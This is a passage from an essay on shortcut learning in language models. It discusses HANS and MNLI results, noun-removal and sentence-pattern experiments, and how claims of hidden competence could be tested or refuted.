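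GPT-4o scored 82% in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* without any examples in its prompt, above the crowdworkers (76%) but below the three linguists (97%). The last row shows the risk of treating HANS as the goal. *C2PO* (2025), which presents a method for removing shortcuts, reports an almost perfect HANS score for a model that gets a third of MNLI wrong. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) finds that results vary so much between unfamiliar test sets that a fair evaluation needs several.

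Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide better evidence about current models. In November 2026, they tested eight large models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on MNLI pairs with all the nouns removed. Without nouns, people often can't tell whether one sentence implies the other. To measure how much of a model's performance survived, they used

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

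where $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the accuracies before and after the change and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its performance above chance.

The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% on MNLI. On ANLI, a dataset built to contain fewer such cues, they kept only 14–29%. Size made little difference, since OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI with 7 billion weights and 70% with 32 billion. The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also wrote new pairs based on recent Wikipedia text. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided telltale words such as negations in contradictions. The middle columns show $R$ without nouns.

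| Model | Kept, MNLI style | Kept, no telltale words | Accuracy with nothing removed, no telltale words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 97 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 97 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | 94 |

All eight models could exploit the cues, but they also scored 93–98% on intact pairs without those cues. A model that uses a shortcut can therefore also manage without it, so relying on a shortcut does not by itself show that the concept is missing. However, the new pairs were fairly easy, and they excluded cues in the hypothesis alone. Unlike HANS, they did not test whether a model would be misled by word overlap.

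*JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, shows a similar pattern. A rule that only checks for overlapping words gets 72% of the test's questions right. On the questions where this rule can't help, GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B grows from 24 to 34 percentage points, so the shortcut had been raising the weaker model's score much more than the stronger one's. But *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that word overlap partly explains large models' good results on inferences from metaphors.

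Newer models also have their own shortcuts. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied sentence patterns (sequences of parts of speech) that tend to occur with particular subjects. A model trained on many questions about countries that share one pattern may treat the pattern itself as a sign that the answer is a country. It may then answer "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as a real question about where Paris is.

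In a controlled experiment, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, with each subject area written in its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts written in another area's pattern.

| OLMo 2 version | Usual pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 93 | 42 |
| 7 billion weights | 92 | 51 |
| 13 billion weights | 94 | 40 |

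The largest version did no better than the smallest. It also gave the expected answer 93% of the time when key words in the usual pattern were replaced by their opposites. The models could produce the facts in the usual pattern, which on the competence reading shows that they clearly had them. But a model that can connect a city with its country only in one kind of sentence has a rather narrow grasp of the relation.

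Shaib and colleagues also report drops in models they hadn't trained. On a test of whether tweets are positive or negative, GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% outside the usual patterns, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 33%. They call these results speculative because they don't know whether either model had trained on the data. Another problem is that they defined a model's usual patterns as the ones in which it had answered correctly. Close variants of patterns that a model has failed on will tend to get lower scores whatever the cause. The OLMo 2 experiment doesn't have this flaw.

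In one medical example, a model was able to give the better answer but often didn't. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose invented patients. Some training cases included an early suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time. The model later diagnosed 65.8% of new cases correctly without a suggestion, but only 37.0% of the same cases with a wrong one. The clinical evidence was the same, so in many of these cases the suggestion must have outweighed a correct diagnosis that the model could otherwise make.

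Extra reasoning also helps with some failures. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that a few examples in the prompt were not enough to stop models from using shortcuts, and proposed step-by-step reasoning as more promising. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a Claude model correctly answered 16–18% of the hardest questions about very complex nested sentences without its reasoning mode, and about 60% with it. The study attributes the remaining errors to a basic limit on how models process structure. That may be right, but most people lose track of much simpler nested sentences, so these errors are weak evidence of a missing concept.

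These patterns support different conclusions. When a failure disappears in a newer model, as BERT's near-total reliance on word overlap has, we learn that training on text can produce the missing ability. But GPT-4o's success on HANS isn't evidence that BERT had that ability, because the two models have different weights and training. If the same model improves when given more time to reason, that is much stronger evidence of a hidden competence. When a failure persists at every model size, as with the sentence patterns, the most likely cause is training data that reward the shortcut, so the failure doesn't show what the model could have learned from other data.

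### Whether anything could refute a hidden competence

Critics complain that defenders of hidden competence always have an excuse. The defenders can blame a failure on the prompt, and if a better prompt doesn't help, they can say the model needed more time, examples, or a different format. Dentella and colleagues raised a version of this worry about tests of grammar, and it is fair. No number of failures can disprove the claim that a model would succeed under some conditions, because the range of possible conditions is unlimited.

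Anyone defending a model's competence should make a narrower claim that names the obstacle in advance and predicts what will happen when a researcher removes it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) offer an explanation specific enough to test. They argue that when NLI models do badly on diagnostic datasets, the knowledge is often present, but the output layer draws the boundaries between labels in the wrong places.

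Researchers could test whether the output layer alone causes BERT's failure by retraining only that layer on some HANS constructions and testing the model on others. Success would support this explanation, provided the same procedure failed with a network that hadn't been pretrained. If BERT still failed, the output layer wasn't the only obstacle, and anyone defending BERT's competence would have to drop the explanation or replace it with one that makes its own predictions.

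For passives, which resisted repair, three results together would make a hidden competence very hard to defend:

- Probes of the fine-tuned classifier identify who did what in passive sentences no better than probes of word vectors without context.
- Edits that reliably reverse these roles in active sentences have no effect in passive ones, even when the model is predicting words.
- After training on varied examples of passives, BERT learns to judge them no faster than a similar network without pretraining.

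A defender who has to explain away all three results has a much weaker case than one who has to explain away only one, because each result needs a different excuse: the probe might be too simple, the edit might miss its target, or the examples might be misleading. If the results came out the other way, the critic would be in the same position.

Claims that a concept is missing can be just as hard to refute, because a critic can attribute any success to memorisation or an undiscovered shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the first explanation. If memorisation explained why models do so well on MNLI without nouns, the effect should have disappeared on pairs written after the models' training. It didn't, so memorisation can't be the main explanation. A critic who blames an undiscovered shortcut should likewise say what it is and give a pair of sentences on which it would produce the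 wrong answer.
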